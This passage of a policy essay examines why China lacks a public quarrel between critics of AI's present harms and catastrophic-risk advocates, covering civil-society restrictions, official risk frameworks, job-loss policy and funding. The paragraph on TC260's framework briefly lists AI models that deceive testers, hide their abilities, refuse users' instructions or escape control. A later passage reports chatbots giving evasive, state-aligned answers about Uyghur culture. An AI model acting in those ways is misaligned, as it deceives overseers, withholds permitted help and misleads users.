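The paperwork can deter people even where officials have no strong objection to the cause. Animal Ethics, which promotes concern for animals, including wild ones, interviewed 18 experts on animal issues in China. It concluded that the government was not hostile to greater concern for animals but gave it low priority. It advised groups to work through Chinese organisations or academics, to frame messages carefully, and to stay away unless they could meet the legal requirements year after year. That would discourage small groups working on unfamiliar causes, including the risks of runaway AI.

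### Why harms critics have more to lose

In English-speaking countries, research on AI's present harms draws much of its support from older causes. People who study biased hiring software work with anti-discrimination groups, and people who study warehouse or delivery algorithms work with unions. ICNL lists broad informal prohibitions in China on advocacy and on work concerning labour, gender and sexuality, religion and ethnic minorities. These restrictions affect nearly all the groups a Chinese critic of AI's harms would seek as allies. Criticising surveillance is even harder, because the gravest Chinese example is the state's own monitoring of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and no group in China could campaign openly against that.

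The police have acted against such groups repeatedly. On 3 December 2015 they detained staff of several labour organisations in Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong. The detainees included Zeng Feiyang, who ran a centre for migrant workers and had helped factory employees bargain with their bosses. State media accused him of using foreign money to stir up strikes. In September 2016 a court gave him a three-year suspended sentence for gathering a crowd to disturb public order.

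Anti-discrimination and women's groups suffered in the same period. Yirenping, one of China's best-known anti-discrimination organisations, had fought employers who refused to hire carriers of hepatitis B. ICNL records that its offices closed in 2014–15. In March 2015 police detained five feminists, some of whom had worked with Yirenping, for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport, and held them for 37 days. An organisation with Yirenping's experience of unfair hiring would have been well placed to challenge unfair hiring by algorithms.

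The case closest to AI is that of Chen Guojiang, a food-delivery rider in Beijing. Chen ran online chat groups where thousands of riders exchanged advice and complaints, and posted videos about how the delivery platforms treated them. In February 2021 Chen accused one platform, Ele.me, of misleading riders about their holiday bonuses, and the complaint spread widely online. Later that month Beijing police detained Chen on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that can cover almost anything. They released Chen nearly a year later. Chen had never registered an organisation, but the authorities evidently treated the network of chat groups as one.

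Researchers who might join forces with workers also have reason to be wary. In 2018, the authorities detained scores of workers who had protested against their dismissal from Jasic Technology, a company in Shenzhen, along with university graduates who had supported them.

These cases show what happened to the sort of organisation an AI ethics movement would have needed, although none of these people belonged to such a movement. People whose concern about AI stays within official priorities, such as protecting children or consumers, face much less risk. In January 2021 the state-backed China Consumers Association publicly attacked companies for using algorithms to exploit their customers.

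### How Concordia AI operates

Catastrophic risk has no comparable group of aggrieved people. Concordia AI is an example of how a group concerned with this risk can exist openly. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile of Concordia's founder for a conference in Singapore, describes it as a "Beijing-based social enterprise", while Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup. Neither term is one of the three legal forms for Chinese non-profits. Its most likely form is a company, since ICNL says that a significant number of Chinese civil society groups register as businesses, but this is a guess from the labels.

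If Concordia is a company, it needs neither a sponsor nor fifty members, and the clause against similar associations does not apply to it. But a company cannot serve as the Chinese partner for an overseas NGO's temporary activity, and ICNL says that groups registered as businesses are ineligible for foreign funding under the overseas NGO law. A company can still charge for advice, and Tse has advised several leading AI firms.

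The nature of Concordia's work probably protects it more than its legal form does. Grassroots groups in far more sensitive fields have also registered as businesses and were still harassed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile of one of Concordia's senior managers, lists engagement with the United Nations and the global AI safety summits, unofficial dialogues between experts from different countries, and research on AI safety in China. Officials can find this work useful, and it doesn't bring angry people together.

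An organisation whose work is bringing people together also has a reason to avoid quarrels. Concordia needs Chinese scientists and companies to attend its meetings, and it needs foreign experts to believe that it can talk to those scientists and companies. If it publicly attacked Chinese colleagues for worrying about the wrong risks, it would lose goodwill and gain little. So even if China permitted many more organisations like Concordia, they might not produce a rivalry.

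### Criticism without an organisation

The quarrel among English speakers gives some reason to doubt that such a rivalry needs independent organisations. Emily Bender is a university professor, and Margaret Mitchell worked for an AI company, Hugging Face. Both could have objected to the pause letter without an institute's backing. A few academics with Twitter accounts were enough to start the quarrel, though independent organisations probably made it longer and louder.

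Chinese critics don't always need an organisation either. On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* (人物, "People") published a long investigation, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"). It described how the software of the two big platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, kept cutting the time allowed for deliveries. The maximum for a three-kilometre trip fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by running red lights and riding against the traffic, which gave the software new data showing that shorter times were possible. The article drew on research by Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and by a Peking University sociologist who had worked as a rider.

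It criticised AI's present harms as sharply as anything published in English that year, and platforms and regulators responded. Ele.me quickly added a button that let customers give riders five or ten more minutes, which many readers mocked as shifting the blame to customers. Meituan promised riders more flexible delivery times. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm".

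So harms critics in China can find an audience without an NGO, at least when their target is a private company. The magazine was not independent in the Western sense, since Chinese periodicals need an officially approved sponsor too. When journalists and sociologists described the riders' problems, the government responded with new guidance. But Chen Guojiang, a rider who organised other riders around the same problems, was in detention less than six months after the article appeared. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the authorities objected much more to organising than to criticism.

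This pattern would leave China with individual critics of AI's present harms but no camp, which is roughly what it has. The *Renwu* investigation is weaker evidence of whether such critics would attack risk advocates if they could. It came out more than two years before ChatGPT made catastrophic risk a popular subject, when a Chinese journalist would have had few risk advocates to attack.

### The quarrel over genetically modified food

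A feud over genetically modified (GM) food is a harder case for the explanation, because it was a public quarrel about the dangers of a technology. Fang Zhouzi, a science writer famous for exposing academic fraud, promoted GM food and in September 2013 took part in a public tasting of GM maize in Beijing. Cui Yongyuan, a well-known television presenter, replied on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, that Fang could choose to eat it and Cui could choose not to. Soon each was accusing the other of dishonesty. Cui travelled to the United States to make a documentary about the dangers of GM food, which appeared online in March 2014. The two men also sued each other, and in June 2015 a Beijing court found that each had damaged the other's reputation and ordered both to apologise and pay compensation.

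The dispute over GM food comes closer to meeting the four conditions for a public rivalry than anything in Chinese AI. Supporters and opponents were recognisable groups, they insulted each other in public, and they disagreed about whether farmers could grow more GM crops, which the government had to decide. The two leading figures argued mostly from their own social media accounts. The dispute suggests that limits on organisations are not enough to prevent a public rivalry.

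The comparison has limits, because Fang and Cui were celebrities who could reach millions of people by themselves, which few AI researchers can do. Food also concerns everyone, whereas in 2023 most people had only just heard of large language models. Organisations also make such quarrels less dependent on the chance that two famous people disagree. Even so, the case shows that the Chinese rules on associations do not stop people from attacking each other over a technology's risks.

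### Has tighter control changed the answer?

The feud is more than ten years old, and there is now less room for such quarrels. Chinese platforms removed Fang's accounts in October 2014, before the court had ruled. In March 2021 the government called on companies, media organisations, internet platforms and the public not to associate with unregistered groups. In 2023 the Party announced a Central Social Affairs Department to oversee its work inside private firms and social organisations. *Freedom in the World 2026*, from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, describes Chinese civil society as "devastated" by a crackdown lasting several years. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; China 2025* reports that the authorities suppressed activism for gender equality and restricted what women could say online.

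ICNL adds that the pressure has encouraged self-censorship among intellectuals as well as activists. If so, control over organisations also affects people who never wanted to start one. A professor who saw what happened to Yirenping or the Jasic students may write about algorithmic discrimination as a technical problem, without saying who is to blame. That weakens the lesson of the GM feud, since someone like Fang or Cui starting out today would have more to fear from the platforms and the police.

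The timing does not fit perfectly, however, because the overseas NGO law had been in force for more than three years when *Renwu* published its investigation. Freedom House says that local civic and labour protests increased in 2025, so repression has not silenced everyone with a grievance. Chinese experts also still disagree openly about many aspects of AI. Tighter control may help to explain why they so rarely name the people they disagree with, but it explains less well why present harms versus future catastrophe is not one of their disagreements.

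Limits on independent organisations also do not easily explain the behaviour of risk advocates. They have a lawful organisation in Concordia, access to state newspapers and places at official conferences. If they believed that work on bias or privacy was taking attention from the danger of losing control of AI, they could say so at little obvious risk, as some of their American and British counterparts did. Restrictions on labour and women's groups would not stop them, and might make the complaint safer, because few organised opponents could answer it.

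## Does a state-set agenda leave the two sides nothing to compete for?

Chinese risk advocates may have no need to complain about work on bias or privacy. In the United States and Britain, risk advocates and critics of present harms were both trying to win over politicians, editors and funders. In China, the party-state sets the agenda for AI policy and has included both groups' concerns. If officials already recognise a danger, the people who warn about it gain little by attacking the other group's work.

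Under this explanation, absorption, experts are quiet because officials have taken up their concerns. It is easy to confuse with restriction, where experts are quiet because the party-state decides which worries people may amplify and they dare not stir people up. The party-state censors some material and, in what the Party calls guidance of public opinion, uses state media and pressure on platforms to steer what people discuss and how alarmed they get. Ending censorship might start the quarrel if restriction keeps experts quiet, but would change little if absorption does.

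### One list of risks

The clearest case of absorption is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The committee published version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to a notice on Xinhua's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026).

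TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into faults in the technology itself, dangers in how people use it, and secondary effects on society. The first class includes algorithmic bias and discrimination, as well as models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also covers foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. The second includes both emotional dependence on robots and cyberattacks that AI agents launch without being told to. The third ranges from changes in social structure to AI escaping human control. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or manage.

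Version 1.0 was already this broad. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it put lost jobs, data centres' electricity use, students' overreliance on AI, and an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes control in a single class of risks. People worried about layoffs and people worried about human extinction could therefore cite the same heading.

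The list has also grown without any concern obviously losing out. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that version 2.0 paid more attention to employment and ethics, and that version 3.0 concentrates on AI agents because models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a copy of the interview on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, presents each change as an addition. The distraction argument has little force against a document like this, because its drafters can cover another danger by adding a paragraph.

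But a shared list of concerns cannot be enough to prevent a public rivalry. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute also listed discrimination and damage to workers among its concerns, and its critics doubted that it was sincere. The Chinese list differs mainly in that a regulator's committee wrote it. Such a committee has more power to act on its list than a campaign group has, and Chinese experts have more to lose by questioning its motives in public.

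The Chinese list is not binding, either. Wen called it a guide rather than a law, though regulators can judge companies against it. No single authority controls everything on it. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan directs American officials to the industry ministry for practical applications and to the Foreign Ministry for international rules, and treats the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planner, as the likely leader of a Chinese delegation.

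### Development and security

Official documents on AI policy describe one large trade-off, between development and security (*anquan*). The standard formula gives the two equal weight, and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, a 2026 state media report on the new framework, repeats it. TC260 also uses the formula, but in the same sentence it calls innovation and development the "first task". People in Party circles go further with a popular saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used this saying as the title of a 2023 analysis, and the headline of Gong Ke's October 2026 interview is similar.

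Chinese policy treats discrimination, job losses and runaway AI all as security issues, so professors worried about any of them argue against the same officials and companies, those that want to move faster. Most of the open disagreement among Chinese experts is about how fast to develop AI.

Policy has moved between the two poles since 2017. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides the years into four periods:

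- From 2017 to early 2020, the science ministry led a push for growth with little regulation. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI jumped from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.
- From 2020 to late 2022, the CAC led a crackdown. It wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, while other regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, so leaders thought they could afford it.
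- From late 2022 to early 2025, the priority was catching up. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, growth had fallen to about 3 per cent, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The NDRC gained influence at the CAC's expense.
- Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, leaders have been confident about the technology and worried about the economy.

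In the Carnegie account, China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. This is plausible, but a theory that uses two causes to explain only four periods can fit almost anything, and the current period already combines confidence in the technology with a weak economy.

The third period is a good test of absorption because Chinese experts had something to compete for. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI. It would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the suggestions.

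For those three months, while the English-speaking quarrel was going on, Chinese experts had a public debate with something real to compete for. In the Carnegie account, they argued over how strict the rules should be, and nobody demanded that the regulation drop discrimination to deal with extinction, or the reverse. This fits absorption well. It is less clear that the two concerns rise and fall together, as the pairing would suggest. TC260 put runaway AI on its list in 2024, while the government was still relaxing its rules for AI companies, so officials can evidently acknowledge a danger when they don't want to regulate it.

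### How job losses became an official concern

Worry about jobs has been both absorbed and restricted. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the next ten years. His article *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that they ranked jobs sixth in 2024. In 2026 they ranked jobs second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest, including discrimination and catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but they do show that Chinese experts will rank these risks against each other when a foreigner asks them privately, which the official list never requires them to do.

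Sheehan thinks officials were slow to worry about job losses because experience led them to assume that new jobs would again replace old ones. Chinese people had seen constant upheaval at work since the 1980s, and output per person had grown 25-fold by 2020.

Several people in AI policy independently told Sheehan that a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan made officials start taking job losses seriously. Baidu was introducing the taxis there in 2024, and in late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ordinary ride-hailing apps, but the part about driverless taxis spread online. About two weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

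The official response came in stages:

1. In the second half of 2025 the government's "AI+" plan, which promotes AI throughout the economy, called for assessments of the risk to employment. A national standard with guidance on how to do them followed a couple of months later.
2. In September 2025 TC260 wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that AI diminishes "the value of labor as a production factor" and sharply reduces demand for traditional labour. A year earlier it had written only that AI was changing "traditional views on employment".
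3. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised documents on employment and AI.
4. In March 2026 the new Five-Year Plan told officials to deal with AI's effect on jobs.

The Beijing labour bureau also publicised a case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss someone merely because AI could now do the job. The law allows dismissal when circumstances change in ways nobody could foresee or control, but Xinhua wrote in a commentary that adopting AI is the company's own choice.

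The national list of AI risks had included job losses since version 1.0, but about fifteen months after the taxi company's letter, TC260 replaced the list's mild wording on them with a blunt warning. In Sheehan's account, no campaign group pressed for the change and nobody attacked the people worried about catastrophe. Official concern about catastrophe grew over much the same period. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech that MIRI quotes. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the regulator flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks in September, and the newsletter covered AI's effect on employment in October. So far neither concern has gained official recognition at the other's expense, although one should have if the two were competing for it.

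However, recognition has required little of the state. The employment assessments were not mandatory, and two months after the labour ministry's promise Sheehan had seen nothing concrete come of it. Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people idle, so generous support for displaced workers looks unlikely. A real compensation programme would be expensive, and might give advocates of other causes something to object to.

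### Worrying about people worrying

Sheehan also reports that the Party is increasingly worried about Chinese people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. State media have published several commentaries that discuss possible policies and try to calm readers. In March 2026 the *People's Daily* argued that AI was not taking people's jobs and recommended lifelong learning as a safety net. *Science and Technology Daily*, another state newspaper, ran a piece headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It asked companies not to exaggerate what AI can do and told platforms to stop promoting the idea that anyone who doesn't use AI will fall behind.

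The party-state has therefore accepted the taxi drivers' concern but is trying to keep others from getting angry about it. It treated delivery riders similarly in 2021, when agencies told the platforms to relax their algorithms while the rider Chen Guojiang was in detention.

Guidance of opinion on AI and jobs is well documented because it is in print, but deletion is harder to establish. One of Sheehan's contacts said that Wuhan's taxi drivers had staged a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system seized up. Sheehan searched online and found no trace of this. Censors may have removed it, but Sheehan notes that they are seldom so thorough, and the story may only be a rumour. Censorship also had limits in the same episode, since the complaint about rice bowls circulated widely before officials responded. Sheehan suggests that tight censorship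 even makes officials more attentive to anger online, because they are watching for it.

The security services have their own reasons to dislike public alarm. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk in a magazine linked to the CAC. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chen began with political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader might cause unrest. Chen was writing about deliberate manipulation, not arguments between professors, but the essay still gives experts reason to hesitate before starting an angry public dispute over AI, particularly one that spreads on social media.

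Restriction explains the tone of Chinese debate better than its content. Experts are allowed to discuss either kind of danger. Labour economists warn in the press about robots, and after Xi's remarks a scientist who warns about loss of control is hardly defying the Party. Neither Sheehan nor Lee mentions an order against comparing the two dangers or arguing over which matters more. The party-state discourages mass anxiety and collective action, and a calm article on whether bias deserves more money than runaway AI would involve neither. If experts badly wanted to have that argument, they could probably do so politely.

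### What people still compete for

A danger can be on the state's list without getting priority, because somebody still has to decide which tests to pay for and which rules to enforce. In China as elsewhere, these decisions favor some interests over others.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report ranking AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the method, which weighs how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but less serious. Loss of control over human-level AI would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon, so it gets "medium-low priority". CAICT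 still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

This ranking is close to what Western harms critics ask for, and risk advocates have a standard answer to it: if a disaster could kill everyone, even a low probability justifies a great deal of effort now. The ranking appeared in a public document and carried some official weight, since its four authors, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, had posts at CAICT, an industry alliance and the ministries of industry and public security. Concordia AI, China's best-known organisation for AI safety, works on catastrophic risk, yet its newsletter summarised the ranking without objecting to it. The newsletter called only one omission "surprising", the lack of any discussion of biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

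Standards show a similar imbalance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than the dangers of the most advanced models. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests focus on dangerous abilities and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. So work on loss of control has been losing the competition for test requirements, mostly to content control, and people who care about discrimination or working conditions have not gained much from this.

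Scientists have pushed back by calling for more attention to catastrophe, not by attacking other causes. Also in November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. With about 40 contributors, they called for international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

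Legal scholars are divided over whether China needs a general AI law, as Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences acknowledges. Zhou wants one soon, and would later add a power for the State Council to suspend AI systems that threaten human survival. Zhou also wants the law to stop AI from improperly expanding the power of public bodies and private companies, a concern that Western readers would associate with harms critics. This dispute, too, is over how much to regulate, and Zhou makes the demands of both camps.

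The fiercest competition is probably between ministries. When several agencies sign a regulation, the order of their signatures reflects their influence and affects budgets and careers, according to the Carnegie paper. The CAC signed the 2023 regulation on generative AI first and the NDRC second, ahead of five others. Lee, who works for an American group concerned with technological competition, says the CAC and the Ministry of State Security favour control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry favour speed. The agencies don't always fit this division. The industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI content, and Sheehan has heard that the NDRC now worries about jobs while the CAC has become more accommodating to companies.

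Lee judges that a smaller community concerned with the most advanced models has much less power than either side. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the scientists who formed CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA's formation.

Chinese experts therefore still have things to compete for under a state-set agenda, but they need to convince different people. Western harms critics went to newspapers partly because voters and journalists can put pressure on politicians. A Chinese scientist who wants a stricter test for dangerous abilities has to convince the officials and engineers who draft the standard, and can do so in a committee or an unpublished memo. Attacking a colleague in the press would not help much, and the colleague may sit on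 the same committee. This is an inference from how the system works, since records of those committee discussions are not public.

At least one Chinese scholar has described the competition openly. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in *China Daily*, Dong (2025) of Tsinghua University argued that nobody can prove whether unemployment, discrimination or superintelligence is the gravest danger, so people define the risk in ways that suit them. Dong wrote that each profession promotes its own value by "warning of technical catastrophe, revealing moral hazards, or predicting labor market upheaval". This would be a fair, though unkind, description of the Western dispute, but Dong applied the argument mainly to countries. In Dong's account, America emphasises existential risk because it has the leading companies, Europe emphasises ethics because it is good at regulation,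 and China calls AI safety a global public good. Dong did not name any Chinese group that exaggerates the danger it focuses on.

### The objection that anquan means political control

Absorption also looks less generous because the official idea of safety includes protecting state ideology and power. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, examined the generative AI standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover a list of risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. Sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standards helped to write treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

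Alex Colville, the project's researcher, asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and replied that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted the government's efforts. These answers were safe by the logic of the sample questions, but a critic of AI's present harms would call them discrimination against Uyghurs in the name of safety.

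Colville's evidence is limited because the sample questions were sold as a supplement to the standard and are not part of it. Colville also accepts that some of the listed risks match international ones. The system has also expanded beyond censorship. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that regulators first built their tools to protect control over information, and have since used them for labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and early safeguards for agents. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment similarly says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China's attention has moved this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

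Even so, the official list accommodates risk advocates' concerns more fully than those of harms critics. Risk advocates want people to keep control of AI, and the Party can endorse that without embarrassment, partly because it expects to hold that control itself. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind. Harms critics can get official support against a delivery platform or a biased algorithm, but not against the state's own use of AI. The state restricts those complaints, which are the critics' most serious, rather than adding them to the list.

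Those complaints could even start a quarrel in China over a different subject from the Western one. According to Colville, contributors to the 2025 standards included ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety, and two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety. A harms critic who could speak freely might accuse these contributors of making censorship respectable. They might reply that they can only make advanced AI safer by working with China's existing regulator. Colville could publish the criticism because the China Media Project is not subject to Chinese censors.

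## Does the absence of effective-altruist funding matter?

In the United States and Britain, effective altruists, who try to do the most good per unit of money or effort, have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Since the mid-2010s, the movement's donors have built up a research field largely separate from the study of bias and surveillance. Critics of AI's present harms came to resent both the amount of money and the philosophy behind it. Very little of this money seems to have reached China, so perhaps advocates on catastrophic risk there never became rich or separate enough to cause similar resentment.

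### What the donors built

The biggest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In its 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported committing $168 million to AI safety, AI security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

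Some of this money creates new organisations. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to one of them, Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving and works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help start organisations it thinks should exist, and it encourages existing ones to pay higher salaries. It sends newcomers to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and to the job board of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation. Someone can train for AI safety, find a job in it and rise to a senior post without working with a person who studies discrimination.

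Critics of AI's present harms objected to effective altruism well before the sums became this large. In November 2022 Timnit Gebru wrote in *Wired* that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. In their March 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism "a dangerous ideology". Longtermism, a view popular in the movement, gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute to fund fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. The critics could now complain about who could afford staff in Washington as well as who got the headlines.

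The donors' investments add to the suspicion. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are heavily exposed to AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that an estimated $40 billion a year in further giving depends on two stock-market listings. If that money arrives, profits from AI will fund much of the work on AI's dangers. That is uncomfortably close to what critics of AI's present harms allege, that the warnings and the industry reinforce each other.

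The critics have donors too, though poorer ones. In October 2025, a group of American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI (Omidyar Network, 2025). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, each member foundation must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. The first $8 million went out in 2026. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* lists grants of $500,000 each to Gebru's institute, DAIR, and to the AI Now Institute, which also criticises AI's present harms.

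Humanity AI's pledge, spread evenly, comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and about a tenth of what it expected to commit in 2026. The Resolution grant is 320 times the size of DAIR's. These figures exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because universities employ many people who study AI's present harms and the foundations also make grants outside the programme. The two sides also draw on different donors. The Ford Foundation was never going to fund alignment, so money for Resolution rarely comes at DAIR's expense. Each side can more easily lose recruits, and the time of journalists and politicians, to the other.

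### A movement that waited to be translated

Effective altruists took an early interest in China but deliberately held back. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd advised against translating the movement's writing into Chinese or publicising it widely in China. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, spoke basic Chinese and had lived in the country for almost a year. His main worry was that a bad first impression would be hard to correct. Many people in Britain and America still thought 80,000 Hours told graduates to earn a lot and give it away, even though the organisation had repeatedly corrected them. In China, a bad start might also attract censorship.

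Todd thought that the obvious Chinese name for the movement, 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differed by one character from the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. Todd suggested that writers quote Mozi, a Chinese philosopher who urged universal concern for all people around 400 BC, rather than Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who inspired much of the movement. Organisers in Germany reported that journalists there kept bringing up Singer's views on infanticide. Todd wanted to begin with private conversations among a few well-chosen people, and to start on written material only once the community had about a hundred members.

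Wang, a Chinese reader living in the West, broadly agreed but said that personal recruitment had its own dangers. Missionary friends had told Wang that, about ten years earlier, police watched religious meetings, limited them to fewer than twenty people and sometimes harassed them. Wang did not know whether this was still true or whether it would apply to effective altruists.

Todd later became keener on expansion and praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a programme in China, as a good example of how to do it. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy was looking for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism. But a commenter on the movement's forum credited Todd, apparently sarcastically, with delaying most Chinese translations for many years.

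A few groups did start at universities. In September 2022 a student at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, founded an eight-week fellowship that introduced the movement's ideas but didn't mention its name in the advertising. In the last semester nine of twelve participants finished. About four made a pledge or trial pledge to give money away, and one strongly considered a career in AI safety. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly but worried about foreign influence, because the group had strong ties to an effective-altruist organisation in Oxford. The organiser also faced pressure to merge with an existing club, and eventually paused the fellowship indefinitely.

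A group of twelve students could not have become a camp in Chinese AI policy, whatever they believed. The effective-altruist movement's donors paid for whole institutes in America, but the movement attempted nothing similar in China.

### "A toxic brand"

In 2023 a writer in China argued in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with risk advocates, that the effective altruism movement was holding back AI safety there. The second post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" and blamed "the idea of altruism itself". The writer said people in China admired someone who worked extra hard at a job but thought volunteering for a charity was childish. The writer also reported that colleagues who heard about the dangers of AI found them interesting and said they might change jobs if AI safety work paid well, but then went back to what they were doing.

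The writer guessed that ten to twenty people in China worked in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. He or she proposed dropping the connection with effective altruism and paying good researchers generously for respectable technical work, such as finding out what happens inside a model. Those researchers would then tell their friends, and the field would gain status.

Some readers thought this was badly wrong about China. One, who had not lived there since 2015, knew many young people who cared about equality and altruism. This reader had recently talked about AI safety in an interview with the Chinese magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek*. The interview had more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and several people had got in touch to say they were interested in effective altruism or AI safety. The writer had also begged people never to translate Eliezer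 Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had drawn many English-speaking readers to the subject, but a commenter replied that a Chinese translation already existed and had good reviews. Another blamed the shortage of AI safety work in China almost entirely on the language barrier.

Others agreed with at least the writer's diagnosis. One suggested that most Chinese families could remember sophisticated people who claimed to serve the public while cheating it. On that view, Chinese people may distrust anyone who advertises their generosity, but not generosity itself.

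All of this is testimony from an unusual group, people who read and wrote English posts about AI risk. The headcount was a guess. The popularity of the magazine interview shows an interest in AI safety, which the writer never denied, but it is much weaker evidence about effective altruism. The writer also hoped to find funding for a move into the field, which may have influenced the advice to spend generously on researchers.

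The writer's advice has held up better than the forecast. The writer saw no field in China after more than five years of effort and expected none after five more on the same path. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* now lists safety researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University, Tsinghua and several other places. The field grew inside established Chinese institutions, mostly without the effective-altruist label. Western critics of AI's present harms could attack longtermism as an ideology and point to its funders, but a Chinese critic of Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao would have had no such target.

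### The money that does reach China-related work

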